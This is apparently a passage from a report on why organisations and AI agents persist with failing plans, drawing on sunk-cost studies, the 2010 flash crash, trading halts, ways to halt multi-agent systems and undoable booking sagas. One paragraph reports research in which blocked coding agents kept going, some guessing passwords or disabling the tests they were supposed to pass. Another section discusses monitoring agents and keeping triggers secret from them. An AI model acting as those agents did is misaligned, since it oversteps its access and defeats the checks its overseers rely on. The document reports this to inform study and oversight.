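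An agent in this game can change a name easily, because it soon forgets the earlier rounds and has nothing else that depends on them. A working collective, however, leaves records. If the heater firm's agents had labelled 10,000 stored orders with the old name, a committed minority might persuade every agent to use a new one, but the old labels would remain. Unless someone converted them, an agent searching under the new name would find no earlier orders and might place them again.

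## Why do organisations and groups of AI agents persist with failing plans?

Even without a lock-in, organisations can persist with failing plans they would do better to abandon. This is called escalation of commitment, and it gives the cost of reversal more time to grow.

### Sunk costs and switching costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that no available choice can recover. A switching cost arises only if people change course. Anyone deciding whether to continue should count the switching costs and ignore the sunk ones, which are the same either way.

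Reversing the wrong forecast after a day costs the heater firm £150,000. Of this, £72,000 is sunk, because the suppliers will keep those deposits whatever the firm decides. The other £78,000 is a switching cost. Suppose the firm could avoid this cost by going ahead, but would have to pay the suppliers another £500,000 for parts that will bring in only £400,000. Going ahead would lose a further £100,000, so cancelling is £22,000 cheaper. But a manager who thinks cancelling would waste the deposits will compare £100,000 with £150,000 and go ahead.

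This way of thinking can delay a reversal for a long time, because each new payment adds to the amount the manager doesn't want to waste, so the case for continuing seems stronger as the losses grow. It is also a mistake to treat a cost as sunk while the money can still be recovered. An hour after the error, the suppliers would still have returned the deposits, and the firm should have counted that money as a reason to cancel.

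### Experiments with people

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the work was 90 per cent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining money to finish the plane. In another group, only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million to start such a plane against the same competitor. In a third group, 10 of 60 would have spent $10 million to start one.

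These comparisons don't quite isolate the sunk cost. Only the first group could get a complete plane for the last tenth of its price, so some students may have thought that finishing it was a bargain.

A field experiment avoids this problem. Ohio University's theatre randomly charged the first 60 people to buy season tickets $15, $13 or $8 for the same plays. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while both discount groups used about 3.3. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly. The final sample had only 54 people, and the early difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, so this is fairly weak evidence of an effect that wore off within months.

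In Arkes and Blumer's best-known question, students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, and then noticed that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But in a later version, students imagined winning a free trip to either place, and 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip to Michigan. They had spent nothing, so a sunk cost can't explain their choice. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, and the first group may have done the same.

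Sunk costs are only one possible reason people persist with a failing plan. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a financial executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while others learned that an earlier executive had chosen. All then saw how the chosen division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about 65 per cent of the new money, more than any other group. The same $10 million had already been spent in every group, so the amount spent can't explain the difference. Staw concluded that people put in more money partly to justify their own decisions.

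Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. In the 1980s Singer and Singer repeated the key condition with 96 people, who gave the failing division only 46 per cent. Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants in 2021, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, found that sunk costs and personal responsibility were both associated with more escalation on average, but it predates the 2021 and 2025 studies. Escalation probably happens, but a firm can't assume that every manager with a failing project will be prone to it.

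### How the reasons change as a project ages

Sleesman and colleagues sorted the causes of escalation into four groups: the project itself, the decision-makers' psychology, their social surroundings, and the organisation's structure. They took this scheme from Staw and Jerry Ross, who thought different causes tend to matter at different stages. In 1993 Ross and Staw published a case study of the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York.

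In 1965, the Long Island Lighting Company set out to build a power plant. *Vicarious entrapment*, an article on escalation, gives the original estimate as $70 million and the planned opening as 1973. The company eventually spent more than $6 billion, over 85 times the estimate, and the plant never operated commercially.

At the start of such a project, the reasons for going ahead are mainly economic. Shoreham was supposed to supply cheap electricity to a growing area. Once costs rise, psychological causes matter more, because the managers who chose the plan want to believe it can still work. Social causes then add to the pressure, because the managers have defended the project to shareholders and regulators, and stopping would mean publicly admitting they were wrong. Finally, the organisation comes to depend on the project through its loans, contracts and staff. Replacing the managers may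 not help by then, because their successors inherit the same debts.

By the mid-1980s the Shoreham plant was essentially complete, but the county government had refused to take part in evacuation planning. Abandoning the plant could have bankrupted the company. Regulators were also more likely to let the company recover the construction costs from its customers if the plant ran, so for the company the money was not entirely sunk. It agreed to give up the plant in 1989, when New York State let it recover much of the cost by raising its electricity prices.

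Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because the escalation there was extreme, so we can't tell from it how often projects go through these stages. It does suggest that the best remedy depends on the stage. If managers are protecting their own past decisions, someone who didn't make them could review the project. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support. Another remedy, from *Deescalation strategies*, is to change what managers have to answer for, but a 2021 replication did not reproduce its effects, and neither remedy would have paid Shoreham's debts.

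### Good reasons to continue

Continuing with a failing plan is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a warehouse costs £10 million to build and will be worth £3 million. No firm should start building it, but a firm that has already spent £8 million should finish, because another £2 million will get it a building worth £3 million. This argument depends on the estimate of the remaining cost. If the managers have already said three times that £2 million would be enough, that is a reason to doubt their fourth estimate.

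Past work can also provide information. Suppose a firm is testing 50 alloys and thinks there is an even chance that one of them will work. After 40 failures, the chance that any of them works has fallen from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. But the chance that the next test succeeds has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 60, because only ten alloys remain. If each test costs the same, the firm has more reason to run the next one than it had to run the first.

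A third reason is reputation, since people may not want to deal with a partner who gives up quickly. In experiments with almost 3,900 participants, onlookers entrusted 29 per cent more money to people who had escalated a commitment than to people who had not. Their trust was reasonable, because those who had escalated later returned 15 per cent more. Still, a manager may gain the reputation while the employer pays for the failing project. Continuing can also be right when others have based their own plans on the existing one.

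An observer who sees only that a firm has continued can't tell these reasons from error. The checks below can help.

| Reason for continuing | What an observer can check |
|---|---|
| The work is nearly finished | How earlier estimates of the remaining cost compare with what the firm then spent |
| Past work taught the firm something | Whether a newcomer who sees the evidence, but not the amount spent, would also continue |
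| Stopping would damage its reputation | Whether the managers would continue if nobody outside could find out |

The general method is to vary the past investment and keep everything about the future the same. Arkes and Hutzel, in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, came close to this by telling some participants exactly how likely a project was to succeed. Past spending then gave these participants no further information about the project's chances, but those with a sunk cost were still more willing to continue. This counts against the rational explanation that people treat past spending as evidence of a project's chances, but leaves the other two rational explanations open.

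### One AI model, alone and in pairs

A language model learns from text written by people with careers to protect, although it has no career itself. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger adapted Staw's exercise for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Role of the model | Trials | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sole investor | 2,000 | Gave a failing division 23 to 26 per cent of the new money |
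| Adviser to an executive | 2,000 | Backed none of 500 plans to reinvest in a failing division |
| One of two models discussing the decision | 500 | Escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials as peers, and in 46.2 per cent with one in charge |
| Executive with personal stakes | 2,000 | Gave a failing division 68.95 per cent of the money on average |

As sole investor, the model did the opposite of what Staw's students had done. After bad results, it gave the division it had chosen earlier $4.65 million of the new $20 million, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave a division chosen by a predecessor. After good results, it gave the division about $14 million, whoever had chosen it.

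When giving advice, the model never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, but it backed moving money away from one in only 12.6 per cent of trials. It backed moving money away from a recovering division in 85.8 per cent. Those answers don't look like careful reasoning about costs, so the evidence that a single model handled the problem sensibly comes mainly from the first study.

In the third study, two models whose earlier choice had done badly exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do next. Peers who decided jointly escalated in 249 of 251 trials. When one model played a vice-president with the final say and the other played an assistant, they escalated in 115 of 249. The model that invested alone had never given its own failing choice more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation in the third study means giving the failing choice more than half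 the money, even the pairs led by a vice-president escalated far more often than the model deciding alone.

It isn't clear why peers escalated more often than the hierarchy. Each peer may have taken the other's agreement as independent support, although both were the same model reading the same case. The results are also inconsistent. They give the average share of money going to one division as 46.2 per cent in the hierarchy and 99.2 per cent among peers, identical to the escalation rates. Those two shares would average about 73 per cent, but the reported overall average is 48.7 per cent. The original data need checking before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

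The fourth study put the model under more pressure by casting it as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years, owned stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's university fees to pay. The model gave that division well over half of a $50 million budget in nearly every trial. The study had no comparison group with the same business facts but without the personal ones, so it can't show which details mattered. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, so the choice may reflect a conflict of interest rather than an error about sunk costs.

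OpenAI has replaced o4-mini several times since then. Running a few prompts thousands of times shows how consistently one model responds to them, but it is weak evidence about other models or about agents doing real work. Staw's case is also famous enough that it may have been in the model's training data.

### Tests on later models

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people in a fishing game. Players fill a net with one kind of animal, and switching to another kind empties the net. The offers keep changing, so switching is sometimes worthwhile even when the net is nearly full. The researchers scored each player on how far their choices departed from the best ones. Zero is ideal, and a positive score means staying with one kind of animal too long.

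People scored 3.17 on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.49 and Qwen3 32B scored 2.67, neither significantly different from people. GPT-5 persisted more than people, scoring 4.55, and filled 36.7 nets to their 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so the researchers could not calculate a score for it. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, scored −1.68 because it switched too soon. The models differ too much for any one of them to represent the rest.

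Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model had to answer questions by searching a small set of documents, and began with a record of ten earlier searches. In some trials those searches had followed a dead end, and in others the record was equally long but irrelevant. Compared with the irrelevant record, the dead-end record made eight of the nine models less likely to switch to a useful line of search, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next.

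Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference. So the agents were probably not defending their own decisions, which is what Staw thought people did. They may have been following the pattern of the earlier work, especially as they were prompted in the main comparison to continue from where they had left off. In a firm, an agent that takes over a failing task along with its full history may therefore carry on in the wrong direction, even though it did none of the earlier work.

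Tests closer to the classic questions have given conflicting results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, whereas people show a difference of about 35 percentage points. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

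Agents also persist for reasons that have little to do with past investment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks and then blocked them, for example by making the files read-only. In 98.6 per cent of the runs where an agent needed outside help to continue, it had seen enough to know this, typically within about eight steps. Yet in a third of runs the agents continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Some tried to guess passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. When they gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. The tool would probably have helped less if the agents had mainly been trying to justify earlier work.

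None of these later tests repeats the comparison between peers and a hierarchy, and no other study published up to late 2026 appears to. A proper repeat would give several current models the same failing project and compare one agent working alone, two peers, and two agents with one in charge. It would also need pairs that had no part in the original choice, to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of responsibility.

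Until someone runs that test, a firm has little reason to expect that putting one agent in charge will prevent escalation. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites Anthropic experiments on other tasks in which telling agents to work as a hierarchy changed little. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), the hierarchy was the arrangement that got stuck. It always worked on whichever part of the problem was worst, and when an attempt failed, that part was still the worst, so it tried again. In 180 of 270 runs, it made no successful change.

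## What do trading halts show about stopping many automated agents at once?

When agents persist with a failing plan, someone outside the group may have to stop them all. Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading by both people and programs when prices cross a set limit. Many of those programs react to one another within milliseconds, so the record of these halts is some of the best evidence on stopping many automated agents at once.

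### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2:42 on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies had fallen 3.9 per cent since the previous day. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, then regained 543 of them in about a minute and a half (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*).

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The company's program targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The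 sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, in which people placed some of the orders, had taken the company more than five hours.

Linking sales to trading volume relies on the idea that a busy market should have plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Suppose the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If short-term traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

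During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs usually hold contracts only briefly, had bought about 3,300 E-mini stock-index futures. They sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., and the price fell 3 per cent. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. By then, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

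At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. During the pause some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes, while prices were rising rapidly. Since the biggest seller carried on as before, the pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return. But prices might have started rising without a pause, and one crash isn't enough evidence to tell.

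### Many separate pauses

Individual shares did worse, even though E-minis were already recovering. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause, and the sudden fall triggered these pauses at about 2:45. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether their systems could cope and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms offered to buy less than usual, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

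Each firm had good reason to pause, but together their pauses left the market with too few buyers. Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Many of these orders had no minimum price. Firms required to quote prices at all times had also left placeholder offers, such as an offer to buy at one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. With the real buyers gone, the exchanges' computers matched sell orders with these placeholders. One stock opened above $40, traded at one cent, and closed above $40. Schapiro thought human involvement would probably have prevented such trades.

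The New York Stock Exchange also had its own rule that slowed trading in a share whose price moved too far. Other exchanges kept trading the same shares automatically, so orders could go there instead. People disagreed afterwards about whether the slower trading drove buyers away or gave them time to arrive.

That afternoon, a pause that covered everyone in one market seems to have helped, while dozens of separate pauses did harm. Separate pauses could also do harm inside a company. If the agents that check payments stop when the data look odd but the agents that make payments carry on, the payments go out unchecked.

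At its lowest, the Dow was down 9.16 per cent on the day, which was not enough to trigger the rule for halting the whole stock market.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40. According to MarketWatch, this covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds. The exchanges could still do this a few hours later partly because the shares and the money had not yet changed hands.

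Cancelling only trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price left many losses in place. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff for cancelling a sale would be $16. Suppose one investor's stop-loss order sells 1,000 shares at $15, another's sells 1,000 at $17, and the price then returns to $40. The first investor gets the shares back because the sale is cancelled, while the second investor's sale stands, at a loss of $23,000. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 37 per cent, so none of those sales qualified for cancellation.

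Moving the threshold to 30 per cent would have helped more sellers, but it would also have taken shares away from more of the buyers who had stopped prices falling further.

Cancelling a trade can also hurt someone who has already acted on it. Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 of the same shares at $15 and sells them a minute later at $20, for a profit of $5,000. Only the purchase price is past the cutoff for cancellation, so the exchanges cancel the purchase and leave in place the sale that depended on it. The dealer now has to buy 1,000 shares at $40 each to deliver them, and the profit becomes a loss of $20,000.

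A dealer who fears that its trades may later be cancelled has reason not to buy when prices are falling fastest. The investigators found that uncertainty about which trades would stand affected firms' willingness to trade, and the SEC approved clearer rules that September.

### The present American rules

In June 2010 the SEC also approved a rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. Exchanges have since replaced this rule with price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. The table shows the main rules as of late 2026. The two daytime bands apply to shares priced above $3, and cheaper shares have wider bands.

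| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | All trading stops for the day |
| Price band for large companies and heavily traded funds | Price moves 5% from its recent average | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit |
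| Price band for most other shares | Price moves 10% from its recent average | The same |
| Overnight price band | Price moves 20% from its daytime or evening level | No trades outside the band, but no automatic pause |

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) says that the first two levels of circuit breaker apply only until 3:25 p.m. According to the SEC, each can halt trading only once a day. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the circuit breakers permanent after years of trial.

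The bands follow each share's average price over the last five minutes. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the price reaches one of these limits, traders have 15 seconds to complete or withdraw the orders that pushed it there. If they don't, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Because the band moves with the average, it limits fast falls but not slow ones. A share can lose 4 per cent every five minutes without leaving its band, and after an hour it will be down 39 per cent.

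Shares hit their limits 97,195 times in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the exchanges that run the bands. Only 10,763 of these led to a pause, so almost nine times in ten the 15 seconds were enough to avoid one. Pauses rose 22.5 per cent from 2024, but the committee saw no need to adjust the bands. Its figures can't show what prices would have done without the bands.

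Exchanges now have fewer absurd trades to cancel, but they can still cancel them. Under the rules of the Texas exchange TXSE (2026), for example, a share may resume trading after a pause without an auction to set its price. If an official then decides that the price used to set the share's trading band was plainly wrong, the exchange can choose another price and treat trades too far from it as clearly erroneous.

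The newest rules cover overnight trading. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that major exchanges would begin overnight trading that evening, mostly to serve investors overseas. Fewer people trade at night, so one large order can move prices further. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore sets a price band for each share before the session starts. If a share closes at $100 and last trades at $104 in the evening, the band runs from $80 to $124.80. An exchange can also choose to halt a share, which then stays halted until the night session ends and there are more buyers. *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours* notes that Nasdaq will also apply its rules on clearly erroneous trades at night.

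### Can a halt bring on the fall it guards against?

If traders expect the market to close when prices reach a certain level, some may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices towards that level. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how it can arise even when every trader is well informed and careful.

The model has two investors and one share, which makes a single payment at the end of the day. The investors see the same news but disagree about how large the payment will be. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more of the share. Without a circuit breaker, the price lies between their two valuations, closer to the richer investor's.

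Now suppose the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls by a set percentage. Anyone who holds shares bought with borrowed money when it closes will be unable to sell if the news gets worse, and may be unable to repay. The optimist therefore has to be out of debt by then. The pessimist must then be willing to hold shares too, so the price has to fall to the pessimist's valuation, however little money the pessimist has.

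The optimist anticipates this and starts selling to reduce debt as the price nears the limit. These sales push the price down, so the same bad news moves it further and the price is more likely to fall to that level than if there were no limit. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the limit and generally grows as it gets closer.

The extra volatility is greatest when the pessimist has little money. Suppose the optimist thinks the share is worth $100 and the pessimist thinks $90. If the pessimist has half the money, the price is about $95 and has to drop by $5 for the market to close. If the pessimist has a tenth, the price is about $99 and has to drop by $9.

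An exchange that sets its limit from past prices can therefore underestimate how often it will halt trading. If, before there was a circuit breaker, prices fell by 5 per cent on two days a year, a 5 per cent limit will probably halt the market more than twice a year.

The model leaves out the main reasons for having a halt. Its traders never have faulty data or need time to think, and its buyers never leave because their programs have paused. Chen and colleagues accept this and present their results as a measure of the harm halts do, to be weighed against benefits that others would have to estimate. Even in their model, a circuit breaker makes very large price swings within a day less common. The model's market also stays closed until the final payment, whereas a trader who expects to sell again in 15 minutes has less reason to panic.

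### What happened after real halts

If the magnet effect is strong, a market that reopens close to a second limit should often hit it. The table shows what happened on seven days when a market-wide halt took effect.

| Market and date | First halt | Second limit | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 30 minutes after a 4.5% fall | About 7.1% | Hit the second limit in 24 minutes and closed early |
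| China, 4 January 2016 | 15 minutes after a 5% fall | 7% | Hit the second limit in 7 minutes and closed for the day |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 15 minutes after a 5% fall | 7% | Hit the second limit again, ending a session of 30 minutes |
| US, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | 15 minutes after a 7% fall | 13% | Did not hit the second limit on any of the four days |

China's rule was new on 4 January 2016, and the regulator suspended it on 7 January. On both days the market behaved as the model predicts. But the regulator had introduced the rule because Chinese share prices swung violently in 2015, and prices might have fallen by 7 per cent that week even without it.

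The distance between the limits also matters, because a falling market will reach a nearby limit more often than a distant one, with or without a magnet effect. After the first halt, Chinese prices had to fall only another 2 percentage points to close the market for the day. The gap in the US was about 2.6 points in 1997 and 6 by 2020.

The trading halts of March 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, are mild evidence against a strong tendency for traders to rush to sell before a halt. On 16 March the S&P 500 closed down 12 per cent, one percentage point short of the limit that triggers a second halt. But on three of the four days with halts, bad overnight news had already pushed prices so low that the first halt came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush to sell before it.

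Seven days are too few to measure the magnet effect, and exchanges only halt markets that are already in trouble. A better test would compare how prices move just above a limit with how they move after equally bad news on days or in markets without one. In the meantime, whoever sets limits for agents can take an easy precaution based on these cases by leaving plenty of room between the first limit and the next.

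### Forced selling with no common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with an additional 100 per cent tariff, and prices fell sharply on exchanges around the world. Over the next day, the exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of their customers' positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

Such a sale happens automatically when a customer has traded with borrowed money and the price falls too far. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 worth of a coin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the trader's $1,000, so the exchange sells the coins before the price falls that far. That sale lowers the price slightly, which may force the exchange to sell another customer's coins. This is a commitment cascade, because each sale is final and helps cause the next. The $19 billion is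 the size of the positions, and the customers' own losses were smaller.

An exchange that halted trading alone would have gained little, because prices would have kept falling elsewhere and its customers could not have sold until it reopened at a lower price. Stopping all the exchanges would have required competitors in many countries to agree.

Prices also differed between exchanges. A token called USDe, designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the largest exchange, Binance, while staying close to a dollar on others. Binance used its own price to value the USDe that customers had put up as security, so it sold positions that would have been safe on other exchanges. It later paid about $283 million in compensation to customers affected by this and similar price gaps. A halt across all the exchanges might have given traders time to buy the cheap tokens and close the gap, as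 buyers did for E-minis in 2010, but nobody knows how much of the selling it would have prevented.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

The American halts rely on several things that groups of AI agents often lack. One is a number that shows when something is wrong. Everyone in the stock market can see the S&P 500, and a sudden fall of 7 per cent is bad news whatever the cause. The heater firm has no such number. Its agents sent six orders in an hour, an ordinary pace, and only the quantities were wrong. A limit on the number of orders would not have stopped them, but a daily limit on the money they could commit might have, if someone had based it on a normal winter.

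Stock trading also takes place at known venues, and every American venue has to enforce the same price bands, so traders can't get around a block by sending the order elsewhere. But an AI agent that loses access to one service may find another that does the same job, much as traders in 2010 could send orders to other venues when the New York exchange slowed down.

Exchanges also have authority over their members, and a regulator has authority over the exchanges. A firm has no such authority over its suppliers' agents and may not even know they exist. Like the cryptocurrency exchanges, each agent would then have little reason to stop first.

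Finally, trades are mostly alike. If an exchange blocks a trader's order at 2:45, the trader can submit it again at 2:50 and lose only time and perhaps a good price. The work of AI agents varies much more, and stopping some of it halfway itself causes damage.

The comparison therefore works best for agents inside one firm, or in a marketplace whose owner sets the rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such marketplaces. Every agent would need a registered identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its actions. Such a marketplace would supply the known venue and the authority that agents now lack.

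The proposed circuit breakers would work in stages. The marketplace would first charge unusually fast agents more per transaction or limit how many requests they could make. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. Someone would then have to classify the problem, and contain it if necessary, before full activity resumed.

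Starting with small measures makes sense, because 15 seconds are often enough to settle a price limit. The triggers are harder to judge, because the proposal gives no figures for them and reports no trial. A jump in transactions may be due only to the last shopping weekend before Christmas. It may also be mistaken for a healthy sign, as in 2010, when the fund company's program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

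Tomašev and colleagues would also keep details of the monitoring secret from the agents, so that they could not work around it. Exchanges, by contrast, publish their limits. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, since an agent can't rush to finish its payments before a limit it doesn't know about. But it would restore some of the uncertainty that made dealers hold back in 2010, because no firm could tell when a halt might stop its agents. A marketplace could publish what a halt does and how it ends but keep the exact trigger secret.

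*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) looks at how to protect everyone else if a halt fails. It warns that a flash crash among AI agents could spill over into the human economy, and suggests giving agents their own currency, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money. Those rules would slow the spread of losses from the agents' market to people's bank accounts. They could not block losses completely because, as the paper acknowledges, a market with no effect on the outside world would be useless. They also would not undo physical work, such as metal a supplier has already started cutting.

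### Stopping agents halfway through a task

A halt can do harm if it catches an agent between two steps that belong together. Suppose one of the heater firm's agents has sent a £12,000 deposit and is about to enter it in the ledger when the firm halts everything. The ledger still shows the deposit as unpaid, so when the agents restart, one of them pays it again. Or suppose an agent that is changing lorry firms has cancelled the first booking but not yet made the second, which leaves the parts without transport. In both cases, a halt a few seconds earlier or later would have led to less damage.

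The obvious remedy is to let each agent finish its current step and then stop. For the 100 agents in the earlier example, this would add at most 100 actions to the 9,000 they had taken by the time someone noticed the mistake. Stopping them immediately would avoid completing those actions, but could leave up to 100 in an unknown state for staff to investigate. Letting agents finish the step is usually better, unless the step is something like deleting a database.

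Agents also hand work to one another. If an agent has asked five others to get quotations and the firm stops only that agent, the other five will carry on and may place orders. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a halt needs a reliable record of every task that agents have started or delegated. Without one, whoever orders the halt can't be sure that everything has stopped.

Some agents should keep running during a halt. If an agent that is cancelling mistaken orders is stopped, suppliers will cut more metal for those orders every hour. Similarly, when a share reaches its price limit, exchanges still let traders withdraw their orders. For the heater firm, a sensible halt would block new orders and payments but allow cancellations. The firm should decide in advance which activities must continue, because during a crisis every department will say that its own agents are essential.

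Restarting the agents needs as much care as stopping them. After a five-minute halt, the same 100 agents would have about 1,000 tasks waiting, and if they all resumed together, suppliers' systems would receive the whole backlog at once. Some tasks would also be out of date, such as an order at a price the supplier had since withdrawn. The firm could restart the agents a few at a time and have each one check its task against current records before acting.

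## How far can agent systems be built so that actions can be undone?

Even a well-run halt does not undo what the heater firm's agents have already done. How much the firm can reverse depends largely on what its engineers prepared before the agents started.

Database researchers developed the standard method in the 1980s. A program with a long task can lock the records it uses so that no other program changes them, but shorter tasks that need those records then have to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting the long task into short steps, each of which frees its records as soon as it finishes. Each step is paired with a compensating step to undo it. If the task fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for the finished steps in reverse order, so that no step loses something it still depends on. The paper calls such a task a saga.

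Engineers later used sagas for tasks spread across several services, such as the trip example in *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*. Compensating for a step in these tasks often requires asking another company to cancel something.

### A trip in five bookings

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) design a saga for AI agents that book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The bookings below come from the paper, but the prices and deadlines are invented.

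| Step | Booking | Price | Compensating step | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | $800 | Cancel by midnight | $150 |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | $600 | Cancel by 6 p.m. | None |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | $70 | Return the ticket | $20 |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | $260 | Cancel by the day before arrival | None |
| 5 | Flight home | $900 | Cancel by midnight | $150 |

Suppose the agent makes the first four bookings and then finds that the flight home has sold out. It cancels the Cologne hotel, returns the train ticket, and cancels the Berlin hotel and the outward flight. The saga has worked as intended, but the traveller has still paid $170 and has no trip.

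Suppose the Berlin hotel's computer doesn't respond to the cancellation request. The agent can't tell whether the request got lost or only the reply did. It can safely try again because cancelling a booking is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. But if the computer is down until after six, the hotel may refuse to return the $600. Further requests from the agent won't help then, and a person will have to call the hotel and argue for the refund.

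An agent that strictly follows reverse order makes this worse, because it won't cancel the flight until it has dealt with the hotel. If that takes until after midnight, the traveller loses the full $800 fare as well, and the total loss rises from $770 to $1,420. Neither cancellation depends on the other, so the agent could cancel the flight while it waits. Chang and Geng's design includes a graph of which steps depend on which, so the system can work out what to compensate and in what order.

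The order of the bookings matters too. If the agent had tried to book the flight home first, it would have had nothing to cancel. It is generally safest to start with the steps most likely to fail and end with those hardest to cancel.

Repeating a booking is riskier than repeating a cancellation. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let agents carry out actions such as renewing a subscription, but blocked the confirmation. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53 per cent of trials. The usual remedy is to attach a unique label to each request so that the receiving service can ignore a second copy. This prevented every duplicate in the three of twelve tasks where the service checked the labels. Most of the other services did not check them, so the overall rate fell only to 45 per cent.

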